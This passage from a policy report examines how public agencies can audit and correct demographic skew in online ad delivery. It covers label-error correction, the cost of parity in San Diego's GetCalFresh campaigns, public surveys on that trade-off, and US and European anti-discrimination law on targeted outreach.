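The researchers then studied audits that run two ads for the same audience at the same time and compare who sees each. They proved that, under their assumptions, wrong labels affect both ads equally, so they cannot create a difference between the ads but always make a real one look smaller. An agency is therefore safer comparing two of its own campaigns than comparing one campaign with an outside reference, where wrong labels can create a false difference, as the example with unequal accuracy showed.

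With BISG's error rates, a true gap of 13 points shrinks to a measured gap of about 4. In one set of simulations with about 650 impressions per ad, an uncorrected audit missed skews in which Black users' true share of one ad was between about 37% and 46%, when an unbiased system would have given them 50%.

To correct for this, Imana and colleagues first measure the error rates on people whose race they know. They then use the reported counts to work out the overall delivery rate and the degree of skew that would have produced those counts. Finally, they estimate how many people of each race really saw each ad and repeat the significance test. In the simulations, the corrected test detected the skews that the uncorrected test had missed.

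The corrected estimate of the gap is more reliable than the corrected test. Undoing the shrinkage enlarges the random error along with the gap. If a reported gap of 4 points has a margin of 5 points, tripling both gives 12 plus or minus 15, which is no more conclusive. The researchers calculate the test's margin from the corrected counts as if they were ordinary data, so the test will probably indicate skew too often when there is none. They tested the method only in simulations and leave uncertainty in the error rates to future work.

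An agency can measure error rates for its own ads by adapting the Durham survey. It could briefly run one campaign for users labelled male and another for users labelled female, and ask visitors from each an optional question about their gender. Suppose 85% of the visitors labelled male are men, and so are 10% of those labelled female. A campaign that Google reports as 55% male would then be

0.55 × 0.85 + 0.45 × 0.10 = 0.51

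or about 51% male. These rates are invented. Real ones would describe people who clicked and answered, who may differ from those who only saw the ad, but they would be better than assuming that every label is right.

### How long to run before judging

Google's *Duration of the learning period for campaigns and what affects it* puts a new campaign's learning period at up to about 50 conversions or three conversion cycles. A conversion cycle is the usual time between a click and a conversion. Data from earlier campaigns can shorten the learning period. For Google's search campaign management tool, *About bid strategy learning in Search Ads 360* recommends waiting two or three cycles before judging a new or changed strategy.

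The state agency's budget and target cost allowed 26 conversions a day, so it could have reached 50 in about two days. The conversion it counted was a second click, which normally follows soon after the first. An agency that gets two applications a day would need 25 days to reach 50.

A campaign can return to learning later. Google says the "Learning" status can appear when a setting is changed, or when a campaign, ad group or keyword is added to or removed from the bid strategy. Learning also continues after the status disappears, so a vendor that adjusts the settings every week may never produce a stable period to measure. According to Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids*, reports on each bid strategy show its status and the delay before conversions, so the agency can record them with the daily data.

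Leaving out the learning period makes sense when the agency wants to know how the campaign will perform from now on. But a public account of who saw the ads should give the full total, with the stable period reported separately, because it would otherwise ignore the people who missed out during the learning period.

After the learning period, the campaign has to run long enough to give a useful confidence interval. The table shows how many impressions are needed for a margin of 2 points either side at 99% confidence. Each row adds a complication to the one above.

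| Complication | Impressions needed |
|---|---|
| None: each impression goes to a different person, with a correct label | 4,100 |
| Each person sees the ad three times | 12,400 |
| Labels are 80% accurate | 34,600 |
| 30% of impressions have no label | 49,400 |

If the state agency's click campaign had about 150,000 labelled impressions in 31 weeks, it would have needed about seven weeks to collect the 34,600. Even then, the margin of error would not account for uncertainty about who the unlabelled users were.

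Conversions take longer to accumulate. Even a margin of 5 points requires about 660 conversions, which takes nearly four weeks at 26 a day. An agency with fewer conversions could judge delivery on impressions first and assess conversions at the end of the year.

The agency should set the end date in advance and run the campaign for whole weeks, since different people may search on weekdays and at weekends. If it checks the figures every morning and stops as soon as the confidence interval excludes the target, it will sooner or later find a skew by chance.

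## Deciding how much total outreach to give up for parity

An agency that finds a gap between delivery and its target has to decide how much total outreach it would give up to close the gap. If the under-served group costs more to reach, moving money towards it reduces total clicks or conversions. The most detailed evidence on this choice comes from GetCalFresh. Koenecke and colleagues estimated how many applications the service would lose under parity, then asked Americans whether they would accept the loss.

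### The experiments in San Diego

In autumn 2020 the researchers ran an English search campaign with a daily budget of $385 and a Spanish one with $115. Some search terms, such as "SNAP", are the same in both languages, so the campaigns could have bid against each other and pushed up the price. To prevent this, the researchers divided the day into six four-hour blocks, ran only one campaign in each block, and swapped the blocks every day so that each campaign ran at all times of day.

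From 28 September to 12 October, both campaigns used Maximise conversions. A conversion from the Spanish campaign cost on average 3.8 times as much as one from the English campaign. From 13 to 25 October, both used a target cost per action of $2.97, and the ratio fell to 1.4.

The lower ratio may overstate how well the second method works. With the same target in both languages, Google aims for the same average cost, which pulls the ratio towards 1 even if Spanish speakers are as hard to reach as before. The campaigns would then leave some of their budget unspent. The researchers scaled the second run's results to what the campaigns spent, not to their budgets, so the results would not show a shortfall in spending. The target was also less than a third of the roughly $10 that a conversion cost under Maximise conversions, so Google may have been buying only the cheapest conversions in either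 language.

### The price of the 23% target

Based on the first run, the researchers estimated that spending GetCalFresh's full daily budget of about $400 on English ads would bring 36 conversions from English speakers and 3 from Spanish speakers. Spending it all on Spanish ads would bring 7 from English speakers and 13 from Spanish speakers. Each campaign reaches a few people from the other group because some people are bilingual, share a computer, or use Google in one language and fill in forms in another.

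Koenecke and colleagues draw a straight line between these two outcomes. They call it a Pareto frontier, which means that no point on it can improve one result without worsening the other. If s is the fraction of the budget that goes to Spanish ads, then

English-speaking conversions = 36 − 29s

Spanish-speaking conversions = 3 + 10s

total conversions = 39 − 19s

To find the budget that meets the 23% benchmark, set

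(3 + 10s) / (39 − 19s) = 0.23

which gives s = 0.415, or about 42% of the budget.

| Budget for Spanish ads | English speakers | Spanish speakers | Total | Spanish-speaking share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36 | 3 | 39 | 8% |
| 20% | 30 | 5 | 35 | 14% |
| 42% | 24 | 7 | 31 | 23% |
| 60% | 19 | 9 | 28 | 33% |
| 100% | 7 | 13 | 20 | 65% |

On these figures, reaching parity means GetCalFresh gets 8 fewer conversions a day, a fifth of the total, because about 12 fewer English speakers and about 4 more Spanish speakers apply. Spending 23% of the budget on Spanish ads, to match the population, would still fall short of parity, bringing the Spanish-speaking share of conversions to only 15%.

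The service could also spend more to reach parity. If extra spending worked as well as existing spending, about $100 more a day would be enough to meet the 23% target and keep the total at 39. About $200 more a day would be enough to meet it without losing any of the 36 English speakers.

The bottom row of the table is the least reliable, because nobody spent $400 a day on Spanish ads, and the Spanish-speaking searchers who are cheapest to reach would probably run out first. The 42% row is safer, because spending $166 on Spanish ads over a whole day is a slower rate than the experiment's $115 over half a day.

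### Three to one or six to one

The table implies that GetCalFresh gives up 29 English speakers to gain 10 Spanish speakers, or 2.9 English speakers for each Spanish speaker. The paper describes the same frontier as a trade of six to one. But its worked example, which puts 20% of the budget into Spanish ads, loses six English speakers and gains two Spanish speakers, a ratio of three to one, which is close to the table's.

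The endpoints do not fit the 3.8 cost ratio either. If the same money buys 39 conversions through English ads or 20 through Spanish ads, each Spanish-ad conversion costs only about twice as much.

Part of the explanation may be that the 3.8 is an average of daily costs. Suppose a campaign spends $100 a day and gets one conversion on Monday and nine on Tuesday. Its daily costs per conversion are $100 and $11, which average $56, although it paid $20 per conversion overall. The Spanish campaign probably brought in about five conversions a day, few enough for a couple of bad days to raise the average a lot. A similar effect could explain the six-to-one figure, but the paper does not show how that figure was calculated.

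The endpoints may also be wrong. If the 3.8 is right and the mix of speakers was the same, $400 of Spanish ads would have produced about 10 conversions a day instead of 20.

At six to one, reaching 23% would leave about 19 English speakers and 6 Spanish speakers a day, a loss of 14 conversions, or 36% of the total. Until someone reconciles the figures, the loss from parity in San Diego is best treated as between a fifth and a little over a third of all conversions. An agency that runs its own test can avoid the problem by dividing total spending by total conversions for the whole period, and by counting applicants by the language they applied in rather than by the campaign that brought them.

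### What Americans said they would give up

Koenecke and colleagues then surveyed the public about this choice. They recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans through Prolific, an online survey platform, and kept the 1,532 who passed checks on attention and understanding. Each person compared six ways of dividing the budget, in all 15 possible pairs. The researchers counted the option each person chose most often as their favourite and weighted the results to match the US population.

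They also varied the trade-off at random. One group saw a "low" trade-off, in which reaching one more Spanish speaker meant giving up three English speakers, and another saw a "high" one, in which it meant giving up six. The other three groups saw invented trade-offs, in which it meant giving up at most one.

| Share of respondents who | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| had the most efficient option as their favourite, low price | 26% | 46% |
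| had the most efficient option as their favourite, high price | 27% | 48% |
| chose the most efficient option over the 23% option, low price | 31% | 49% |
| chose the most efficient option over the 23% option, high price | 37% | 58% |

The researchers emphasise that most people in both parties favoured something other than the most efficient option (the top two rows), but this is weaker evidence than it seems. When two options tied, the researchers picked the one with fewer Spanish speakers. Under that rule, someone who clicked at random through all 15 pairs would have a 27% chance of being counted as favouring the most efficient option, which is the same as the figure for Democrats.

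Democrats do not appear to have been guessing. In a direct choice between the most efficient option and the 23% option, guessing would have produced an even split, but 63% to 69% of them chose the 23% option. Republicans split almost evenly when parity meant giving up less outreach, and a majority preferred efficiency when it meant giving up more. The survey is good evidence that Democrats would accept some loss of outreach for parity. It shows that many Republicans would too, but not that most of them would, however small the loss.

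Doubling the stated trade-off ratio modestly raised support for efficiency, by 6 points among Democrats and 9 among Republicans in the direct choice, and by only 1 or 2 points in the count of favourites. One possible reason is that people care about the shares and pay little attention to the totals. Another is the discrepancy in the ratio. If the options in the high-ratio group followed the published endpoints, those respondents also saw a ratio of about three to one.

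### One applicant against several

The survey also asked respondents more directly to choose between recruiting one Spanish speaker and recruiting three English speakers (six in the high-price group). Most people in both parties chose the larger number. Taken literally, that answer means spending nothing on Spanish ads at those prices, yet many of the same people had picked options that included such spending.

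The two answers conflict only if each applicant has a fixed value. Suppose every English-speaking conversion is worth v_E to a respondent and every Spanish-speaking one is worth v_S. The value of a budget split is then

v_E × (36 − 29s) + v_S × (3 + 10s)

which rearranges to

(36 × v_E + 3 × v_S) + s × (10 × v_S − 29 × v_E)

The first bracket does not depend on s. If v_S is less than 2.9 times v_E, the second bracket is negative and the best choice is to spend nothing on Spanish ads; if v_S is more than 2.9 times v_E, it is to spend everything on them. At exactly 2.9 times, every split is equally good, so no pair of fixed values makes a middle option the single best one.

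Many respondents did pick middle options, so for them the value of another Spanish-speaking applicant must have depended on how many there already were. Someone might think the fourth Spanish speaker of the day is worth five English speakers, because three is so few, but the tenth is worth only two. If each additional Spanish speaker meant 2.9 fewer English speakers, that person would keep buying Spanish ads for a while and then stop.

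An agency that consults the public should therefore ask people to choose between whole outcomes, such as 36 and 3 or 24 and 7. Asking them to weigh one person against several invites them to compare individuals and hides how unequal the starting point is. Careless answers to questions about whole outcomes can also produce middle choices, so the agency can show a few pairs twice to see whether people answer them the same way.

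### Whose preferences count

The survey did not target the people with most at stake, because the researchers lacked the money to translate it into Spanish or to recruit food-benefit recipients. People who had received the benefit and Hispanic Spanish speakers who did take part answered much like everyone else, and the gap between the political parties was far larger. The researchers do not treat this as conclusive. The survey also left out people who identify with neither party, and it sampled the whole country, although the applicants lived in California.

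Some answers probably reflected feelings about the groups rather than about efficiency. In the versions where English speakers cost more to recruit, Republicans were still the most likely to favour recruiting as many English speakers as possible, though most of them did not. This suggests the true preference for efficiency is somewhat lower than the main results indicate. Other biases could have had the opposite effect, because respondents may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted or sided with the smaller group as the underdog.

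Respondents could also be generous with a non-profit's advertising budget without giving up anything themselves. Far fewer of them supported affirmative action at work (12% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats), which might affect them personally. A state agency spending tax money could meet more resistance than GetCalFresh did.

GetCalFresh acted on the results anyway and brought its Google budget roughly in line with the 23% benchmark. This was reasonable for a service that already wanted to reach a fair share of Spanish speakers. The survey would be weaker support for the same decision by an agency in a mostly Republican state, which should survey its own residents.

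### How people judge cost and equity in schools

A different kind of survey suggests that the public notices inequality more readily than cost. In *Effectiveness, efficiency, and equity tradeoffs in public programs*, Meier, Davis and Xu (2023) described an imaginary school district to about 1,600 Americans. They randomly varied the share of all pupils who passed their tests, the share of low-income pupils who passed, and spending per pupil. Each figure was at the state average or about 6% above or below it. A second experiment with about 900 people replaced low-income pupils with African American pupils.

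Respondents rated the district as more effective when either pass rate rose, and the two rates had about the same effect. A rise in either rate also made them more comfortable sending their own child there. Spending had no detectable effect on either judgement. As in the GetCalFresh survey, responses differed by party, and a rise in low-income pupils' results improved Democrats' ratings of the district's fairness about three times as much as Republicans'.

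Meier and colleagues also found that the weight people gave to one figure did not depend on the others, and they conclude that the public is unwilling to trade effectiveness for equity. That conclusion goes too far, because nobody in the experiments had to give anything up. If people simply add the two pass rates, they will accept a loss in one for an equal gain in the other, which is a trade at a fixed rate. The GetCalFresh survey found something different, perhaps because its options covered a much wider range. The pass rates in Meier and colleagues' experiments moved by only 5 points in either direction, too little for a preference for balance to show clearly.

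The result on spending is more useful to an agency. Telling residents that parity raises the cost per application from $10 to $13 may mean little to them. They are more likely to weigh the same choice if it is described as "eight fewer applications a day overall, but four more from Spanish speakers."

### What fairness costs a platform

The price also depends on what the agency means by fair. Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery*, used the simulation described earlier to compare several definitions. Three of them are relevant here:

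- *statistical parity*: the same fraction of each group sees the ad
- *equality of opportunity*: among people who would click on the ad, the same fraction of each group sees it
- *predictive parity*: among people who see the ad, the same fraction of each group clicks

In the most unequal case, men clicked on 4.8% of ads on average and women on 0.5%. Statistical parity cost the platform 4% of its revenue from the slots the ad competed for. Predictive parity cost about 0.01%, and equality of opportunity cost similarly little.

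The fairness definitions that give up the least total outreach do so because they barely change who sees the ad. With no fairness rule, under 2% of women see the ad in this case, against 16% of men, yet click rates among viewers are already close to equal, so predictive parity lets the platform carry on almost as before. An agency that wants women to hear about a programme would gain next to nothing from it, even if the resulting figures looked good.

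When other advertisers pay more to reach women, the platform can achieve statistical parity by showing the ad to fewer men. This is the levelling-down problem from the debate about equality. In one set of runs, once other ads were worth about twelve times as much for women as for men, the platform did best by showing the agency's ad to nobody. Baumann and colleagues found that a second rule, which keeps the total number of impressions the same as before, prevents this. More women then see the ad, fewer men do, and the platform earns less.

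These percentages come from 1,000 simulated men and 1,000 simulated women with invented click rates, so they can suggest which definitions lead to larger losses but don't forecast any platform's losses. They also aren't comparable with GetCalFresh's loss of a fifth or more of its conversions, because GetCalFresh had a single budget and nothing else to sell. A platform that shows an ad to someone less likely to click gives up only the difference between that ad and the next best one.

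Who bears the burden of parity is partly a matter of choice. When GetCalFresh moves money to Spanish ads, some English speakers no longer see an ad. If the service raises its budget by $200 a day, its funders pay. Under a rule imposed on the platform, the platform pays at first, but Baumann and colleagues warn that it could pass the cost on to advertisers through higher prices unless regulation stops it.

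### Whether the ads bring in anyone new

All these calculations count every conversion as a gain. If most applicants would have applied without the ads, the agency gives up much less by moving its budget than the totals suggest.

The best test of GetCalFresh's advertising used Facebook and Instagram. *Retargeting Social Media Outreach for SNAP Take-up* (Rogers, 2024) studied 16,510 people in Los Angeles who had filled in nearly all of a GetCalFresh application but had not signed it. Rogers randomly assigned 11,810 of them to receive ads from late November 2021 to the start of February 2022, and the rest to a control group. He used county records to track monthly enrollment, so the result did not depend on Facebook's own figures.

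The ads had no detectable effect. Among people not already enrolled, the estimated change was −0.03 percentage points, and the top of the 95% confidence interval was 0.36 points. Even at that upper limit, the $1,800 campaign would have added about 43 people, at $42 each.

Platform figures from GetCalFresh's earlier Facebook campaigns had suggested a much lower cost for the same kind of audience, $1.27 per application. At that price, $1,800 would have bought about 1,400 applications. Some applications don't lead to enrolment, but that could hardly explain the whole difference. A simple before-and-after comparison would also have misled the service, because enrolment in the control group rose by 0.6 points during the study without any ads.

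Rogers takes the clicks, over 10,000 for each ad, as a sign that people found the ads interesting. The exposure figures are hard to believe. An average of 5.5 views per person would give at most 65,000 views in total, but the paper also reports that 5,000 people saw the ads at least 15 times, which alone makes 75,000. This does not affect the enrolment result.

The experiment also included a Spanish-language ad, sent to 1,145 people. Enrolment in that group was 1.5 points lower than in its control group in the second month, but the difference soon faded. Rogers treats this result as speculative, and the group was too small to show whether Spanish ads work better or worse than English ones.

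This result may not apply directly to Google Search. The campaign spent only about 15 cents per person. It used the reach objective because Facebook had just restricted GetCalFresh's ability to optimise for conversions. Its audience had already found the service and stopped. Someone who types "how to apply for food stamps" is more ready to apply, but may also be more likely to find the form without an ad.

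The share of applicants who are truly new can reverse the verdict on parity. Take the invented rates used earlier, under which 20% of English-speaking and 80% of Spanish-speaking applicants would not have applied without the ads:

| Budget | Conversions (English, Spanish) | Applicants who would not have applied otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| All English ads | 36 and 3 | 9.6 |
| 23% target, using the published endpoints | 24 and 7 | 10.5 |
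| 23% target, at six to one | 19 and 6 | 8.5 |

Parity brings in more new applicants than the supposedly efficient option with the published endpoints, but fewer at an exchange rate of six to one. An agency that knows neither the exchange rate nor the share of new applicants cannot tell which option is more efficient.

The agency can measure how its ads affect applications from each language group by turning the ads off in randomly chosen zip codes for a few weeks and comparing applications there with those elsewhere. People in those zip codes will miss the ads during the test, but without it the agency may spend money for years on ads that have no effect.

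### Georgia's Medicaid campaign

Advertising can fall far short when the obstacle lies elsewhere, as it did in Georgia. Corpus and Koenecke cite the state's Pathways to Coverage programme as a warning about relying on online ads. The programme, which began in 2023, offers Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to poor adults who work, study or volunteer for at least 80 hours a month.

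The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that about 4,300 of the roughly 240,000 people who might qualify had signed up by the end of the first year. ProPublica reported a first-year target of 25,000, citing the state's agreement with the federal government, but a state official told State Affairs that Georgia had never set a first-year projection.

In July 2024 the state gave the consulting firm Deloitte a seven-month, $10.7 million marketing contract. By late April 2025, about 7,400 people were enrolled in the programme. If the campaign caused all of the net growth since the previous summer, it cost roughly $3,500 per additional person. A state spokesperson pointed instead to the 1.6 million visitors to the programme's website, but website visits can be a poor measure of enrolment.

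Online advertising should not be blamed for this. About 60% of the contract went on television and radio ads. A nonprofit researcher quoted by KFF Health News said about 45% of applications were unprocessed at one point, which advertising could not fix. According to WSB-TV's report on a federal audit, federal officials also said enrolment suffered because people had to show they had met the work requirement in the month before they applied.

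In the contract's statement of work, Deloitte (2024) undertook to focus on the groups with "the highest likelihood to enroll". An agency gives Google the same instruction when it chooses Maximise conversions, with the same risk of passing over eligible people who are harder to persuade. The contract set no enrolment goal, overall or for any group, so the state had no agreed standard for judging who had been missed.

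Enrolment has since grown to more than 20,000, according to *Georgia Helped Inspire the Medicaid Work Rules* (Lumpkins and Whitehead, 2026). The programme was due to expire at the end of 2026 unless renewed. The state had meanwhile approved another $10 million of marketing, with more community meetings and a text-message campaign. Nobody ran a control group, so it is unclear whether these efforts, faster processing or the passage of time caused the growth.

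### Comparing ads with offline outreach

An agency can close some of the gap with offline outreach instead of ads. In San Diego, reaching the 23% target through ads without losing any English speakers would cost about $200 more a day and bring in nearly 8 more Spanish speakers, at about $26 each. If a Spanish-language radio station, a church or a community group can bring in an applicant for less than that, the service should spend the extra money there first. At six to one, the ads would cost more per applicant, so offline outreach could also cost more and still be cheaper than ads.

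Direct mail is one candidate. Rogers cites an experiment by Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in which letters to older people raised food-benefit enrolment at a cost of about $20 per person enrolled, half the most favourable estimate for the Facebook ads. This is also a stronger result than a $20 conversion from Google would be, because it counts only people who would not have enrolled without the letters. But Spanish speakers of working age might respond differently.

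Outreach can also go through local organisations. ProPublica contrasts Georgia with North Carolina, which let people from rural communities and communities of colour help design the outreach for its 2023 Medicaid expansion. North Carolina aimed to enrol 600,000 people in two years and did so within one. The comparison is unfair to Georgia's marketing, because North Carolina's programme had no work requirement and was much easier to sell.

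Offline outreach doesn't always work either. Georgia's contract included $250,000 a month for teams who handed out brochures at community events. ProPublica watched one team drive two hours from Atlanta to a rural health fair, where only a handful of people asked about enrolling. Residents spent their time at the other stalls, where local people offered nappies and blood pressure checks. Joan Alker, who studies such programmes at Georgetown University, said that states usually hire local non-profits that already have relationships with low-income communities.

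An agency can compare these channels fairly if it gives each one its own web address or phone code and records each applicant's language. These records show which channel each applicant came through and let the agency work out what it cost to bring in each language group. To learn how many applicants would not have applied otherwise, the agency would still need to withhold the outreach from some randomly chosen areas, as with the ads.

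## Checking what the law and platform rules allow

Before an agency aims ads at a group, it has to know whether uneven delivery could be unlawful and whether correcting it by group could be. By late 2026, US federal agencies had largely stopped pursuing unintended disparities, but they were treating deliberate efforts to even out group shares as possible discrimination. A state agency that leaves skewed ads alone may therefore run less federal legal risk than one that corrects them by race or sex. The answer to either question can also depend on state law.

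### When uneven delivery may be unlawful

US law is strictest about ads for housing, jobs and credit. The Fair Housing Act, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act all forbid intentional discrimination, such as a landlord hiding an ad from Black users. Advertisers rarely intend the skew that automated bidding produces, so a challenge would more likely rely on disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral practice can be unlawful if it harms a protected group more than others without good justification.

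In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to abandon the disparate-impact doctrine as far as they could. The effect differs between the three laws. For housing, HUD (2026) proposed in January to rescind its disparate-impact rules. As NCSHA's *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule* explains, HUD wants to leave the question to the courts, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. Tenants could therefore still sue if the rules were rescinded, although Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* warns that enforcement could become harder.

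For employment, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so federal agencies can decline to enforce it but cannot repeal it. The rules on credit have changed most. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule, *12 CFR Part 1002*, issued in April 2026, declares that the credit law does not recognise disparate impact. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

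These laws matter when an agency advertises a job, a public housing flat or a state-backed loan, but not when it advertises food benefits or tax information. Corpus and Koenecke describe ads for public goods as outside anti-discrimination law. That is fair for the three sector laws but too broad for a government, because the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause binds every state agency, and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money.

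The Constitution gives little protection against accidental skew. The Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a racially uneven effect does not by itself violate the Constitution. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a sex discrimination case, it held that knowing about the effect is not enough either. Challengers have to show that officials acted at least partly because of the harm to the group. An agency that sees 55% of its impressions going to men and keeps the campaign running knows about the skew but probably doesn't intend it. Emails showing that it kept the campaign because it preferred male applicants would be evidence of intent.

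Title VI regulations used to ban unintentional discriminatory effects as well as intentional discrimination. The Department of Justice (2025) removed this ban from its regulations on 10 December, and the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) followed in June. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Education Department did the same in July. Each federal department has its own Title VI regulations, so a state agency should check those of the department that funds its programme.

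The practical loss may be small. Private individuals have been unable to sue under these regulations since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), and the Department of Justice describes its own enforcement since then as "minimal and sporadic". Title VI has never covered sex, so it would not have applied to the state agency's male skew.

An agency can still measure who its ads reach after the repeal. The Justice Department kept a provision that recipients should have racial and ethnic data on who benefits from their programmes. It also still accepts statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination, so an agency that audits its ads should assume that a court or regulator may read the results.

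Some states are stricter than the federal government. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003 forbids state and local government from using methods of administration that have the effect of discriminating by race, national origin or gender. An Illinois agency whose ad delivery has a large, known skew towards men would therefore face more legal risk than the federal position suggests. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

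### European findings on Meta's job ads

European equality bodies have taken the opposite view. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had discriminated by sex in how Facebook showed job ads to Dutch users. In October 2025 France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion about Facebook in France. Both cases began with tests by the campaign group Global Witness, which placed job ads without targeting them at men or women and found that Facebook delivered many of them according to gender stereotypes.

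Both bodies treated the result as indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, which does not require proof that Meta meant to favour either sex. Neither decision binds Meta as a court judgment would. Both concern the platform's responsibility for employment ads, so they do not settle whether an advertiser would be liable or whether the same reasoning covers an ad for a grant or a benefit. A European public employer would still be unwise to ignore a delivery report showing that almost no women saw its vacancy.

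### The ruling on redirected outreach

The closest US ruling on correcting outreach by group concerns jobs in broadcasting. In 2000 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio and television stations, required them to advertise vacancies widely because it believed that word-of-mouth recruiting reproduced the makeup of the existing workforce. Under Option A, a station chose from 13 kinds of activity, such as job fairs and internships, and did not have to report anyone's race. Under Option B, it could design its own programme but had to report the race, sex and referral source of every applicant. The FCC promised to investigate stations that reported "few or no" women or minority applicants.

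The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia struck the rule down. Ginsburg (2001), in *Md/dc/de Broadcasters Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, set out the court's reasoning, which runs as follows:

1. The threat of an investigation pushed stations using Option B to seek more minority applicants.
2. Recruiting budgets are finite, so stations would do this by moving effort away from other people.
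3. Some non-minority candidates would then never hear about a job, solely because of their race. This is unequal treatment, so the rule had to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test.
4. It failed, because it covered stations with no record of discrimination and because collecting race data made sense only if fair outreach drew applicants in some predetermined ratio.

A footnote in the court's ruling describes a choice that closely resembles dividing a modern ad budget. An employer that could reach the most good candidates with a large newspaper ad would instead run a smaller one and spend the difference on advertising in a publication aimed at minorities. GetCalFresh faced the same trade-off, since meeting its 23% benchmark meant about 12 fewer English-speaking applicants a day. However, GetCalFresh divided its budget by language, while the court was ruling on race.

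The fourth step is a problem for a racial reference distribution based on population. The court thought that assuming each race will respond in proportion to its share of the population was contrary to equal protection. An agency would need another reason for the target, such as evidence of specific past discrimination in the programme.

Ginsburg also wrote that if the FCC had wanted only broad outreach, it would have examined the outreach rather than the resulting applications. By that reasoning, a target for who sees the ads is easier to defend than a target for who applies.

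### How far the ruling reaches

The decision binds federal trial courts only in the District of Columbia. In its Supreme Court brief, *Minority Media and Telecommunications Council v. MD/DC/DE Broadcasters Associations*, the Department of Justice argued that the appeals court had misapplied settled standards to one set of facts, and that the ruling might have little effect beyond the case. It still asked the Supreme Court not to hear the case, partly because the FCC could do its job through Option A alone. The Court declined the case, and the FCC's replacement rule, *Radio and television broadcasting*, emphasised outreach to all qualified candidates.

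In one respect, a state agency that divides its own budget by race is in a weaker position than the FCC was, because the agency has made the choice itself. The court had to show that the FCC was pressuring private stations.

In another respect, its position is stronger. A job goes to one person, so a candidate who never hears of it loses a chance that someone else takes. Food benefits go to everyone who qualifies and applies, so an English speaker who misses the ad loses useful information but doesn't lose the benefits to someone else. Business grants from a limited fund are closer to jobs, and an agency advertising them should expect the ruling to carry more weight.

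### The argument that wider outreach denies nobody a benefit

The FCC argued that outreach only enlarges the pool of applicants, and that nobody has a right to compete against fewer rivals. Another federal appeals court had accepted a similar argument in *Allen v. Alabama State Board of Education* (1999), finding that outreach to one race puts no one at a disadvantage if it broadens the pool. That court later vacated its decision, so it has no force as precedent.

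Judge David Tatel and two colleagues thought the full District of Columbia court should have reheard the broadcasters' case. According to the Department of Justice, he objected that the panel had relied on speculation. He argued that a station could reach its whole community without telling fewer white men about its jobs, and that broadcasters could sue if the FCC ever applied the rule unfairly.

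Who is right depends largely on the budget. If it is fixed, every dollar for one group comes from another, so some people will see fewer ads and the panel's argument is hard to answer. If the agency adds enough money to keep the existing ads running, as GetCalFresh could have done, Tatel's argument is better. The panel also anticipated this, replying that an employer with a larger budget would still have to divide it as the FCC wanted. But that is an objection to the purpose of the spending, since everyone who would have seen the old ads still sees them.

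The panel treated the stations' ordinary advertising as neutral, so it counted any change made for racial reasons as a departure from equal treatment. It had no reason to consider whether an ad auction is neutral, and an auction may not be. If Google's predictions draw on a user's inferred gender, men may already be getting more ads because of their gender, and an agency could argue that it is removing unequal treatment rather than creating it. This argument seems strong in principle, but the agency would have to show what Google's predictions rely on, and Google does not disclose that.

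### Race, sex, language and other traits

Courts apply different standards to different traits. A government that classifies people by race needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored method. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina shows how rarely a programme meets that standard. A general wish for proportional advertising would almost certainly fail to meet it.

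Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to sex classifications, which must serve an important objective and be substantially related to it. Ginsburg noted that the FCC's rule might have survived this test for women, but the court struck down the whole rule because the FCC had always treated women and minorities together. In *Mississippi University for Women v. Hogan* (1982), the Supreme Court said that a state can favour one sex to make up for a disadvantage only if members of that sex actually suffer one related to the classification. Women's 39% share of US businesses is some evidence of such a disadvantage. A finding that women in the state had been seeing fewer of the agency's own ads is more relevant, because the correction would address that problem directly.

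Language is usually the easiest of the three to defend. Courts have not treated it as a protected trait in its own right, and Spanish ads have the obvious purpose of reaching people who cannot read English ones. But language can be a legally risky proxy for national origin. An agency has a stronger defense if it defines the group as people who prefer to read Spanish, as GetCalFresh's form did, than if it writes "Hispanic residents" in its plan and uses Spanish ads to find them.

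Courts apply the most lenient constitutional test to distinctions based on age or income, and almost any reasonable purpose satisfies it. The Age Discrimination Act of 1975 also applies to federally funded programmes, with exceptions, including one for programmes that another law reserves for a certain age group.

State constitutions can be stricter. California's has banned preferential treatment by race or sex in public employment, education and contracting since 1996. In *Hi-Voltage Wire Works v. City of San Jose* (2000), the state's Supreme Court applied the ban to a city programme that had contractors make special efforts to contact firms owned by minorities and women. Ads inviting businesses to bid for state contracts fall under contracting, but ads for food benefits fall outside all three areas.

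### Federal guidance since 2025

In July 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi sent federal agencies a memo on unlawful discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Releases Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination* (2025) describes the memo's best practices as non-binding but also raises the possibility of losing grants. For an agency that depends on federal funds, that possibility may matter more than whether the practices are binding.

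DLA Piper's *DOJ memo provides guidance on prohibited discrimination practices* (2025) lists the memo's examples of unlawful conduct, including giving priority to women-owned businesses for contracts and requiring half of an internship's participants to be women or from under-represented minorities. A target of showing half of all ads to women looks similar to the internship example, but seeing an ad does not get anyone selected for anything, and men can use the website on the same terms.

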